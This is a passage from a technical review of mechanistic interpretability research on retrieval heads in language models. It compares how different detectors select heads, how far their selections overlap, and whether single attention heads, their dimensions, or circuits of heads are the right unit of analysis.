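| Copy score and question attention, top 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 (50%) | 4 (6%) | 0.33 |
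| Two needle-test detectors | Qwen2.5-7B | about 36% | about 8% | 0.22 |
| Two needle-test detectors | OLMo-2-7B | about 64% | about 8% | 0.47 |
| Write score and activation patching, top 10 | Qwen3-8B | 2 (20%) | 0.1 (1%) | 0.11 |
| Write score and activation patching, top 10 | Gemma-3-12B | 3 (30%) | 0.1 (1%) | 0.18 |
| Pointer and writer scores, top 100 | Four vision-language models | 35 to 47 | 8.7 | 0.21 to 0.31 |

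The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is the easiest to interpret because they also measured how consistently QRHead picks the same heads from different examples, using the same model and number of heads. QRHead shares 32 of its top 64 heads with the copy score, and 51 to 53 with its own selection from different examples. Switching to the copy score therefore replaces 32 heads, compared with the dozen or so that would change with new examples alone.

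Bayram compared two detectors that use the passphrase test and are meant to find copying heads. One is the loosened copy score, which is measured only at the position where the answer begins. The other supplies the correct answer token by token and scores the attention from those tokens back to the needle. The two agree on barely a third of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B. In OLMo-2-7B they agree on nearly two thirds, and the rank correlation over all heads is 0.54. A later run gave Jaccard values of 0.14 for Qwen and 0.36 for Mistral 7B.

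Rounding errors don't explain this. Bayram ran all the models with weights compressed to 8 bits and repeated the detection in OLMo-2-7B at 16 bits. Of the 91 heads that qualified in either run, 86 qualified in both.

Gema and colleagues found the smallest overlaps when they compared LOCOS with activation patching. They patched each head's activity from a run with the needle into a run where the needle was missing or scrambled, then measured how much the correct answer gained on its strongest rival. Both methods mostly picked heads in late layers, but rarely the same ones.

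In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also selected several heads in the first layer, which patching did not. Gema and colleagues offer two explanations. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, so LOCOS overrates them. Alternatively, other heads may be able to do the same job, so testing one head at a time underrates them. The first explanation seems more likely to me for this experiment. Backup heads can hide a head's value when we remove it from a working model, but they can't easily hide what its output adds when we insert it into a run that lacks the answer. Patching heads one at a time would still miss those that work only in combination.

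Park and colleagues found that pointer and writer scores share four to five times as many heads as chance would predict. Three further models gave similar results, with 31, 40 and 46 heads in common out of 100. Part of the excess arises because both scores pick many heads from the same layers. In the four main models, layers 18 to 27 contain 71 to 82 of the top 100 pointer heads and 47 to 60 of the top 100 writer heads. If each list kept its number of heads from that band but the heads were chosen at random, the lists would still share about 12 to 16. The actual overlap is well above that, so the scores also agree to some extent on individual heads.

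InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which different companies trained from the same language model, share 86 of their top 100 heads by pointer score. Switching to another company's model and training data therefore changed the selection much less than switching definitions within a single model.

### The scoring rule and the moment of measurement

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. For instance, the copy score and question attention differ in rule, timing and detection data, so we can't tell from the 8 heads they share out of 32 which difference matters most.

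Park and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the scoring rule. They computed both scores at the same token of the same prompts, and the two scores still picked sets that shared fewer than half their heads. Retraining the writer score's retrievers reproduced 93 to 96 of its top 100 heads, so the training of the retrievers doesn't explain the difference between the sets.

One remaining difference between the scores is the number of candidate photographs. Restricting the writer score to the pointer score's short list didn't make the two agree. The restricted writer score had a rank correlation of only 0.40 to 0.53 with the pointer score, compared with 0.57 to 0.76 with the original writer score. The split-half test showed that the short list makes the ranking noisy, which lowers both correlations. But in all four models, the restricted ranking was closer to the original writer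 score than to the pointer score.

The moment of measurement can matter as much as the rule. Park and colleagues repeated both measurements a few tokens after the usual position and again at the end of the prompt, just before the answer:

| Heads in common with the original top 100 | 1 to 4 tokens later | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer score | 72 to 87 | 50 to 60 |
| Writer score | 59 to 72 | 16 to 33 |

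Moving the writer score from the original position to the end of the prompt changes which heads it selects more than switching to the pointer score at the original position does. The original heads can still work at the end of the prompt. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the original writer heads kept 98% of their accuracy there, so the ranking must have changed mainly because other heads had become about as accurate. In InternVL3.5-4B, the original heads kept only 32%.

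The result helps explain how Bayram's two detectors could differ so much on the same passphrase test. One measures a single moment and the other covers the whole answer, so a head that begins the copying and a head that continues it could each qualify under only one detector. But the detectors also differ in what they score highly, so this experiment can't separate the two causes.

### The detection data

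*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (October 2026) keeps the scoring rule and timing fixed and changes only how the evidence appears. The study inserts a six-digit number into long videos, where either a synthetic voice reads the digits or a banner shows them for one second. The rest of the video, the question and the answer stay the same. The study scores heads by calibrated question attention and keeps the top 5%.

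In eight models that accept both sound and video, 69% to 83% of the selected heads were the same for the spoken and the displayed number. Unrelated sets would have shared fewer than three heads. Over all heads, the rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.92. This is close to how well QRHead agrees with itself on new questions, although the models and cut-offs differ. Which heads retrieve the number seems to depend little on whether it is spoken or displayed.

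The correlations were lower between spoken digits and photographs, where the model had to find a different kind of content. Content also mattered more than format in Li and colleagues' image tests. The spoken and displayed tests are unusually alike because the model is asked for the "secret number" in both. Their overlap therefore probably overstates how well a head set would carry over to a new task.

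Synthetic examples are a more practical concern, because most detectors rely on them. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 to handle longer texts, using either real or synthetic examples of three tasks. The tasks were to answer a question from one relevant paragraph, to combine facts from three paragraphs, and to cite the documents that support a statement. The synthetic examples ranged from paragraphs written by a language model to lookups in lists of random four-character strings.

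The retrieval heads that emerged from training on synthetic data overlapped heavily with those from training on real data, though poor synthetic data produced fewer of them. Zhao and colleagues also compared the full lists of head scores by cosine similarity, which needs no cut-off. The more closely a model's scores matched those from training on real data, the better it did on the real task.

Two models can have nearly the same set of retrieval heads even though the heads work much better in one of them, and overlap figures don't measure that difference. On the single-paragraph questions, Llama reached an F1 score of 0.83 after training on real data and at most 0.49 after training on synthetic data. When Zhao and colleagues patched a strong model's activity into a weak one at the heads the two had in common, the weak model improved.

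This experiment changes the data used to train the model, so it doesn't directly test how detection data affects which heads are found in a fixed model. Zhang and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim that heads found by copying transfer poorly between domains. Both claims can hold if a model uses similar heads for real and synthetic versions of one task but different heads for different tasks.

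A detector can also fail on new data even when the same heads still do the retrieval. Copy scores fall almost to zero on NoLiMa, so we would learn little about retrieval by comparing the heads they select there with those they select on plain needles. If Gema and colleagues' analysis is right, the copy score and LOCOS should rank heads similarly on plain needles and differently on NoLiMa. They tested this by ablating heads, but measuring the overlap on plain needles would be a more direct test.

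### The cut-off

The copy score and question attention overlap more on a broad group of heads than on the strongest ones. Their overlap rises from 25% to 50% with a larger cut-off, and chance explains little of it. If we subtract the overlap expected by chance from both the actual and the largest possible overlap, what remains of the actual overlap is 23% of the remaining maximum at the smaller cut-off and 47% at the larger one.

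The ranks that Park and colleagues list for individual heads show the same pattern. Counting the heads near the top of both lists gives these overlaps:

| Heads selected by each score | In common, across the four main models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 or 1 |
| 20 | 4 to 6 |
| 100 | 35 to 47 |

The best pointer head, which is the same in all four models, ranks between 33rd and 55th as a writer. The best writer heads rank between 22nd and 51st as pointers. So a strong head by one measure usually ranks fairly high by the other, but not high enough to make a short list. LOCOS and activation patching share 2 or 3 of their top 10 heads. That is a smaller proportion than the 35 to 47 of the top 100 that the pointer and writer scores share, but more than those scores share in their top 10.

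Raising the cut-off can also lower the agreement. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* compares a fixed list of heads with the heads active at each step of an answer, and the Jaccard similarity falls as the list grows from 20 heads to 50 and 100. This happens because the number of heads active at a step doesn't grow with the list. If ten heads were active and the list contained all of them, the similarity would still drop from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.1. Jaccard values are therefore hard to compare unless both sets are the same size.

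### One ability or several stages

The detectors may all be measuring one ability, each with its own errors. Or they may be finding different stages of a process in which some heads locate the relevant text and others transfer its content to the answer. In the second case, head Y in the invented example locates the text and head Z transfers its content, while head X may do some of both.

Random error alone does not explain the disagreement well. Two measures of the same quantity with independent random errors should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Bayram's detector had a rank correlation of 0.90 with itself at a different numerical precision. If the second detector were equally reliable, the two should correlate at about 0.9, but they correlated at 0.54. This is only a rough check, since the precision test reused the same kind of examples and nobody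 measured the second detector's reliability. But for QRHead and the writer score, too, each method's own results match each other far better than they match those of competing methods.

The first reading therefore requires the detectors to make systematic errors, and such errors are easy to find. Any rule based only on the attention peak can miss a head with a strong attention sink, and the write score can miss heads whose output later layers have to transform. Two detectors could then select quite different heads from a single population of retrieval heads.

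One of Bayram's experiments is consistent with this. Most current models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of dimensions in the query and key vectors, some quickly and some slowly. The slow dimensions help a head distinguish positions that are far apart. Bayram zeroed the 16 slowest of 128 dimensions in half the heads that each detector had selected. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the passphrase test fell by 92.5 percentage points with one head set and by 100 with the other, although the sets shared only about a quarter of their heads.

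Bayram's conclusion that the finding doesn't depend on the detector is fair for Qwen, but the choice of detector made a large difference in Mistral 7B. There the intervention lowered accuracy by 20.5 points when heads were chosen by attention peak and by 100 points when they were chosen during the answer. Applying it to supposedly unimportant heads in the same layers lowered accuracy by 41.5 points with the attention-peak detector and had no effect with the other. The attention-peak detector had evidently left important heads in its control group. These are single runs, and an earlier run with the same detector gave quite different figures for the control, so the exact sizes aren't reliable.

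Even the Qwen result has another explanation, which is that the heads both detectors selected might account for most of the effect, while the rest of each set adds little. Park and colleagues tested this for pointers and writers and found that removing the heads that appeared on both lists usually did the most damage. Nobody has run this test for the two passphrase detectors.

*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, the October study of sound and video, gives some support to the idea of a general ability. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 14 heads were in the top 20 for both spoken and displayed numbers. Removing them lowered accuracy on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, by 22.3 points more than removing random heads from the same layers. Removing 14 heads selected for finding photographs lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points more than removing random heads. Across eight tasks and two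 models, the heads shared by sound and video had the larger effect in 15 of 16 cases, though their effect was statistically significant in only half. The study uses one detector throughout, so it shows that question attention picks out something general, but not that other detectors measure the same thing.

The evidence for stages comes mainly from when and where the heads act. Question attention finds useful heads before the model starts to answer, and these tend to be in the middle layers. In three of Park and colleagues' four main models, the best pointer heads are in layer 21 and the best writer heads are in layer 24. Masking QRHeads also does more damage than masking copying heads, which fits because if the model failed to locate the needle, every later head would have nothing to transfer. But a supporter of the first reading could say that the copy score is just a worse detector.

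Locating text and transferring it are most plausibly distinct jobs, with many heads contributing to both. The overlaps between the sets of heads are several times larger than chance, which doesn't fit a strict division into locators and transferrers. Copying heads also rank passages better than the average head does while the model reads the question, and QRHeads continue to attend to useful text while the model writes. The present evidence favors this explanation over pure measurement error, but systematic errors could still account for much of the disagreement between methods.

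Ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two readings, because both predict that removing either head set will harm retrieval. Tasks that rely mostly on either locating or transferring would be more informative. A researcher could test locating by asking the model which numbered paragraph contains a passphrase, and transferring by clearly marking that paragraph and asking the model to repeat the passphrase. If the detectors find different stages, removing the QRHeads should do more damage in the first task, and removing the copying heads should do more in the second. If the detectors measure one ability, removing the better head set should do more damage in both. The separation wouldn't be perfect, since the model also has to transfer the paragraph number to its output in the locating task.

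A second test would disable the copying heads and force the QRHeads to attend to the needle while the model answers, as Kahardipraja and colleagues forced heads to attend to a poem title. The model should recover the answer at least in part if the QRHeads have the same ability as the copying heads, but not if they can only locate text.

Overlap studies would also be more useful if they applied each scoring rule during both the question and the answer, using the same model, examples and cut-off, and then repeated everything on fresh examples. If the stages explain most of the disagreement, different rules applied at the same stage should agree more than one rule applied at different stages. Park and colleagues measured at two points in the prompt, which allows a partial check, and the result is mixed. The pointer score agreed with itself across the two points more than it agreed with the writer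 score at one point, but the writer score agreed with itself less than it agreed with the pointer score. Both points come before the answer, so the comparison between locating and transferring is still missing.

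## Whether a single head is the right unit

Comparing detectors by the heads they select assumes that a single head is the right unit. Retrieval might instead depend on something smaller, such as a few dimensions inside a head, or larger, such as a chain of heads in different layers. The heads involved might also change from one word of the answer to the next, in which case no fixed list of heads would describe retrieval well.

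### Why researchers count heads

The case for heads starts with the fact that their outputs add. Elhage and colleagues show this in one line of algebra, where $r^h$ is the result of head $h$ and $W_O^h$ is its slice of the output matrix:

$$\begin{bmatrix}W_O^1&\cdots&W_O^H\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}r^1\\ \vdots\\ r^H\end{bmatrix}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_O^h\,r^h$$

Each term of the sum comes from one head. Setting $r^h$ to zero removes head $h$'s term and leaves the layer's other terms unchanged, so switching off a single head is a well-defined operation.

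Additivity alone doesn't favor heads, though, because one head's output can also be split into a sum over its value dimensions, and several heads' outputs can be grouped into one term. The softmax distinguishes heads, because each head computes its own attention weights and applies them to all its value dimensions. A head is therefore the smallest part of the model that independently selects which positions to read from. Its value dimensions aren't independent units, because the head's output depends on the value and output matrices only through their product. Mixing the dimensions in one matrix and undoing the mixture in the other would leave the model unchanged.

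The separation also holds only within a layer. Later layers read the total, so removing a head can change what every later head does.

Mostly the same heads qualify as retrieval heads before and after a model is trained further, which supports treating the single head as the unit. That overlap would be very unlikely if retrieval moved freely between heads.

### A set that changes with each word

Even if the set of retrieval heads is stable over training, different heads could do the copying at different steps of a single answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (February 2026) tested this with needles that read "The magic word is" followed by a long random code, and applied the copying rule separately at every step of the answer.

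In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, and 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. The Jaccard similarity between the heads active at a step and the fixed top 20 averaged 0.35. It averaged 0.28 between the heads active at consecutive steps, so roughly 6 of the 13 active heads stayed active from one step to the next.

Some turnover follows from the definition, because a head with a copy score of 0.7 copies at only seven steps in ten. The rule is also all or nothing, so a tiny shift in attention can remove a head from the set. Chance alone could produce similar figures. If 20 heads each copied at a random half of the steps, about ten would be active at any step and about five of those would be active at the next, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33.

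The paper also argues that the active heads aren't just rotating within a slightly larger fixed pool. It cites the fall in Jaccard similarity as the fixed list grows, from 0.35 for the top 20 to 0.21 for the top 50 and 0.124 for the top 100. But a longer list lowers the similarity by itself. With 13 active heads, the similarity for the top 100 can't exceed 0.13, which is close to the measured value.

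The published averages also give a minimum for the overlap. The union of the two sets contains at least as many heads as the list, so the number of shared heads is at least the Jaccard similarity multiplied by the list's length:

| Model | Heads active per step | At least this many in the top 20 | In the top 50 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
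| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 9.2 | 15.1 | 18.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

These estimates come from averages and assume that both averages cover the same steps. If they do, the top 100 heads include nearly all the active heads in four of the models and about nine tenths of them in Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least 138 heads outside the top 100 copied at some point, but together they account for at most 0.6 active heads per step. The results therefore show that a list of 20 heads is too short, but they are consistent with a fixed pool of about a tenth of the model's heads.

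The paper also argues that the active heads are irreplaceable. At each step, the researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B once, found the heads that were copying, masked them and ran the step again. Accuracy fell almost to zero. Masking the same average number of heads from the top of the fixed list reduced accuracy much less.

This comparison favors the step-by-step set, because the researchers chose heads that attended to the answer at that step. All of those heads were active, whereas a fixed list of the same length includes some idle heads and misses some active ones. The test compares removing all the copying with removing part of it, so it can't show that a step needs those particular heads. A better control would mask heads that were active at a different step of the same answer. The scoring also magnifies small losses, since one wrong character makes the whole code wrong. If a code took 20 tokens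 and masking reduced the chance of getting each one right to 90%, the model would produce the whole code only 12% of the time.

In a further experiment, the researchers masked up to 20 active heads and looked for others that began to copy. When they masked at least five, an average of 4.5 to 7 of the newly copying heads came from the fixed top 20. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero. This resembles incomplete self-repair and suggests that heads can partly replace one another. The researchers counted replacements at the step that had the most, so the count overstates how many were available throughout the answer.

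The paper also reports that the model's final internal vector predicts which heads will copy later. The strongest correlations were 0.97 for the same step, 0.93 for the next step and 0.92 for the one after. The same-step figure is unsurprising because the final vector already includes the heads' outputs. The researchers interpret the later correlations as a sign of planning. However, all the needles had the same wording and the same kind of code, so the model's place in the answer could explain much of the pattern.

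Choosing heads afresh for each step has some practical value. For questions from HotpotQA, the researchers hid the text from the model except for passages around the tokens that a few chosen heads attended to most. They trained a small network to predict the best heads for each step, using the attention ratio that excludes sinks. These are the F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Heads used | Predicted for each step | Fixed list | Fixed random heads |
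|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.559 | 0.510 | 0.376 |
| 10 | 0.388 | 0.377 | 0.371 |
| 20 | 0.397 | 0.381 | 0.375 |

With ten or more heads, the predicted heads' advantage over the fixed list nearly disappears, and neither method does much better than random selection. The researchers tested the other four models only with five heads. The predicted heads did slightly better than the fixed list in three of them and worse in Llama-3.2-3B (0.499 against 0.539). A fixed list summarizes reasonably well where copying can happen, but it doesn't show when each head copies.

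### Part of a head

Retrieval could also depend on only part of each head, such as the slowest of the dimensions that the model rotates to encode position. For a head with 128 dimensions, or 64 rotating pairs, the query-key product is

$$q_t\cdot k_j=\sum_{i=0}^{63}|q_i|\,|k_i|\cos\left(\varphi_i+(t-j)\,\theta^{-2i/128}\right)$$

where $|q_i|$ and $|k_i|$ are the lengths of the two vectors in pair $i$, $\varphi_i$ is the angle between them before rotation, and $t-j$ is the distance between the tokens. In OLMo-2-7B, $\theta$ is 500,000. The fastest pair turns full circle about every six tokens, and the slowest takes more than two million.

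Bayram zeroed some of these dimensions in the model's 30 highest-scoring heads, about 36% of those detected, and measured recall on 200 passphrase tests of 4,096 tokens:

| Dimensions zeroed per head | Recall without the slowest dimensions | Recall without random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Removing the 16 fastest dimensions had no effect, and neither did removing the 16 slowest from non-retrieval heads in the same layers. Removing the 16 slowest from the retrieval heads raised perplexity on ordinary text only slightly, from 2.17 to 2.19. Bayram credits Chiang and Yogatama (2025) with first showing that retrieval heads depend on their slow dimensions, and adds these controls.

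In this test, the slow dimensions seem better suited to matching content wherever it appears in the text than to measuring how far away it is, although Bayram concludes that they carry information about long-range position. Under the formula, even the fastest of the 16 slowest pairs turns by only about 12 degrees over 4,096 tokens, so its contribution hardly depends on distance.

The experiment shows that some parts of a retrieval head matter more than others, but it doesn't identify a smaller unit that could replace the head as the unit of analysis. The slow dimensions mattered in the retrieval heads but not in neighboring heads, so a researcher still has to find the retrieval heads first. No small group of dimensions was critical. Removing the eight slowest lowered performance by 1.5 points, while removing 64 random dimensions lowered it to 37.5%, which suggests that the faster ones help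 too.

The function isn't confined to single heads either. Removing 16 dimensions from one head at a time never changed recall. In Qwen2.5-14B, Bayram removed the slowest eighth of the dimensions from different shares of the retrieval heads. Recall fell by 4.5 points when 30% of the heads were altered, by 58.5 points at 50%, and by 97.5 points at 100%. The unaltered heads were evidently enough for the task until about half the set had lost its slow dimensions.

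### Heads with several functions

A head may also have functions that don't correspond to particular dimensions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining what heads do in ordinary text and reports several case studies from Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that one of the model's heads helps measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, the head also links the two parts of years that the tokenizer splits, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

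Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head has several unrelated functions, because its query, key and output vectors form separate clusters for these three behaviors. A label based on line width would have missed two of them. Luger and colleagues write that a head's behavior in ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. This is a concern for retrieval heads because most detectors use narrow tasks.

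Another head in the same model was first noticed for selecting the right option in multiple-choice questions. It does something similar in ordinary text when the model classifies the sentiment of a passage or continues a dialogue. Each time, the head attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies that content to the output. This is close to what people usually mean by a retrieval head. Luger and colleagues think this head probably has one function, but they aren't fully convinced because they can't yet describe the function precisely enough to check it against every example.

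### Functions shared between heads

Several heads can also perform one function together. In attention head superposition, a model spreads each function over several heads and uses each head for several functions, which lets it perform more functions than it has heads.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why a model might do this. A head's output depends on the token it reads from, not the token it writes to, so a head reading a given token in a given context always writes the same thing, varying only in strength. If the task requires more kinds of output from that token than the model has heads, the model can't give each kind its own head.

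A made-up example with two heads shows a way around the limit. The text mentions Paris, and the model may be asked for the city, the country or the language. Whenever head G attends to "Paris", it adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" and 3 to that of "French". Head H adds 4 to the logit of "France" and 3 to that of "French".

| Question asks for | Heads that read "Paris" | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "France" | Logit of "French" |
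|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | G | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Country | H | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Language | G and H | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The two heads together make "French" the top answer, though neither would alone. If a researcher removed head G, the model would answer the language question with "France". A write score would credit both heads with "French", but a ranking of single heads can't show that the answer depends on the combination.

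Researchers still disagree about how to interpret toy models of attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team describe attention superposition as one of their priorities, motivated partly by a toy model. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* objects that researchers may have misunderstood the algorithm. If they start with the wrong list of functions, the model will appear to mix them even if its own functions are cleanly separated. The objection applies to retrieval too, since people brought that category to the model.

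Sparse decomposition is one way to avoid choosing the categories in advance. He and colleagues (2025) proposed a version called low-rank sparse attention, in which they train a substitute for an attention layer to match the original layer's output as closely as possible. The substitute has many more heads than the original, but each writes in only one direction, and only a few can be active at any position. In the example above, a successful decomposition could have separate heads for the city, the country and the language.

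The number of units in such a decomposition depends partly on how many heads the researchers allow, and the substitute may match the layer's output without dividing the work as the original does. For retrieval, the useful test would be to score the new heads with the existing detectors and see whether removing a few of them damages retrieval more selectively than removing original heads. Luger and colleagues suggest a similar check, splitting their head with three behaviors into separate heads and testing whether together they reproduce the original.

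### Chains and groups of heads

Many functions need heads in more than one layer. Elhage and colleagues describe the connection between two layers by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights. The product, which they call virtual weights, shows how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. Induction heads depend on this kind of connection, as do Bick and colleagues' gather and aggregate heads.

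Luger and colleagues found a case that most retrieval detectors would handle poorly. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the apparently irrelevant word "a". An earlier head had attended to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written information about Zambia at the position of "a". The later head, which often links a place with something that doesn't belong with it, was responding to that information. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

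The model needed both heads to connect the nonprofit's name with "Ivory Coast". A detector that marked "chikumbuso" as the relevant text would detect the earlier head and miss the later one.

A head's role also depends on the rest of the model. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (October 2026) repeated the long-text training of nine small models with the attention layers' query, key, value and output matrices frozen. In the design with the narrowest heads, the average number of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7 with or without freezing. Across all nine models, 60 of the 65 heads that qualified after full training also qualified after frozen training. The frozen models could still adjust the overall scaling of queries and keys, but most of the change must have come from the heads' inputs. A head can therefore become a retrieval head with almost no change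 to its own weights.

Gema and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the heads they find with LOCOS. Activation patching of one head at a time picks out mostly different heads, so they describe the top LOCOS heads as a circuit that matters collectively, not as individually essential parts.

For saving memory, the natural unit is the key-value group, since its heads share one cache. Gema and colleagues averaged their write scores within groups and found that in Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring of 288 groups are in the same late layers as the ten highest-scoring heads. They suggest keeping full-precision keys and values for these groups and compressing the others, but they haven't tested this. They also warn that other detectors find important heads in the middle layers too.

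Groups of heads that share keys don't seem to retrieve as units. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has seven heads per group, Bayram found that groups with any retrieval heads had 2.1 on average, and fewer than 4% of those groups consisted entirely of retrieval heads. Bayram describes the retrieval heads as spread across groups, not clustered within them, but they are more clustered than they would be by chance. If the model's 59 retrieval heads were scattered at random over its 112 groups, the groups with any would average about 1.25. Shared keys may make the heads in a group more alike, though the concentration of retrieval heads in certain layers would also raise the average.

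### What happens when heads get wider

Designers decide how many heads a layer has, so a natural unit should behave sensibly when they change the number. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* provides a direct test. The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion parameters and varied the width of the heads that can attend to the whole text. They reduced the number of heads as the width increased, so that the total size of the attention layers stayed the same. The table shows averages over three training runs, with retrieval heads defined by a copy score of at least 0.1:

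| Dimensions per head | Heads that can attend to the whole text | Retrieval heads | Share | Score on RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 31.3 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 41.2 |

The number of retrieval heads stayed roughly level each time head width doubled. It would have halved, from 7 to 3.5 and then 1.75, if retrieval needed a fixed number of dimensions or if a fixed share of heads became retrieval heads. The models seem to need a certain number of separate attention patterns, however wide the heads are. This is some of the better evidence that heads are a meaningful unit.

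The same result makes the proportion of retrieval heads much less meaningful. Wu and colleagues' figure of about one head in twenty partly reflects how many heads the designers divided each attention layer into. With fewer, wider heads, one in four can qualify even though the number of retrieval heads hardly changes.

The models are small, and the researchers counted heads only on tests with a single needle. In the design with the widest heads, the count ranged from 4 to 9 across runs. The RULER scores had standard deviations of 4 to 8 points. Models with 3 billion parameters showed the same ordering, at 35.9, 36.7 and 50.9, but the researchers trained only one model of each design.

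They also tried widening only part of each head. With 48 heads, widening the queries and keys gave an average RULER score of 37.8, while widening the values gave 31.3. The extra width therefore seems to help mainly in determining where a head attends. This fits the softmax argument that a head is a unit because it has its own attention pattern.

### Heads as handles

A head can be a useful unit for working with retrieval even if it is not a natural part of the model. To compress a cache or build a training contrast like Ma and Okazaki's, engineers only need a list of heads whose removal or protection affects retrieval predictably on new texts. A retrieval head with two other functions can serve this purpose if those functions rarely matter for the task. Heads are also convenient because researchers can record their attention and switch them off without retraining the model.

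Switching off a head removes everything it does, so removing only part of its reading mechanism may do less collateral damage. Bayram's strongest selective result came from zeroing 32 dimensions in each of 30 heads, which lowered recall by more than 80 points. Those 960 dimensions are less than 1% of the 131,072 across all the model's heads. It isn't clear how much better this is than masking the same 30 heads completely, because Bayram's whole-head test masked all 87 retrieval heads.

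A list of retrieval heads can be useful without showing how the model is organized. A cache method based on the list can work well even if many heads outside it contribute to retrieval and many heads on it have other functions. To say that a certain fraction of the model is responsible for retrieval, researchers would need evidence that the boundaries between heads match the boundaries between the model's functions.

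A direct comparison of units could provide some of that evidence. Researchers could remove just enough whole heads to halve accuracy on a retrieval test, do the same with slow dimensions, units from a sparse decomposition, and connections between pairs of heads, and measure the harm to unrelated tasks in each case. The unit whose removal did the least harm would be the best one to intervene on. If it was the same unit across many models and kinds of retrieval, that would also be good evidence that it is a natural part of the model.
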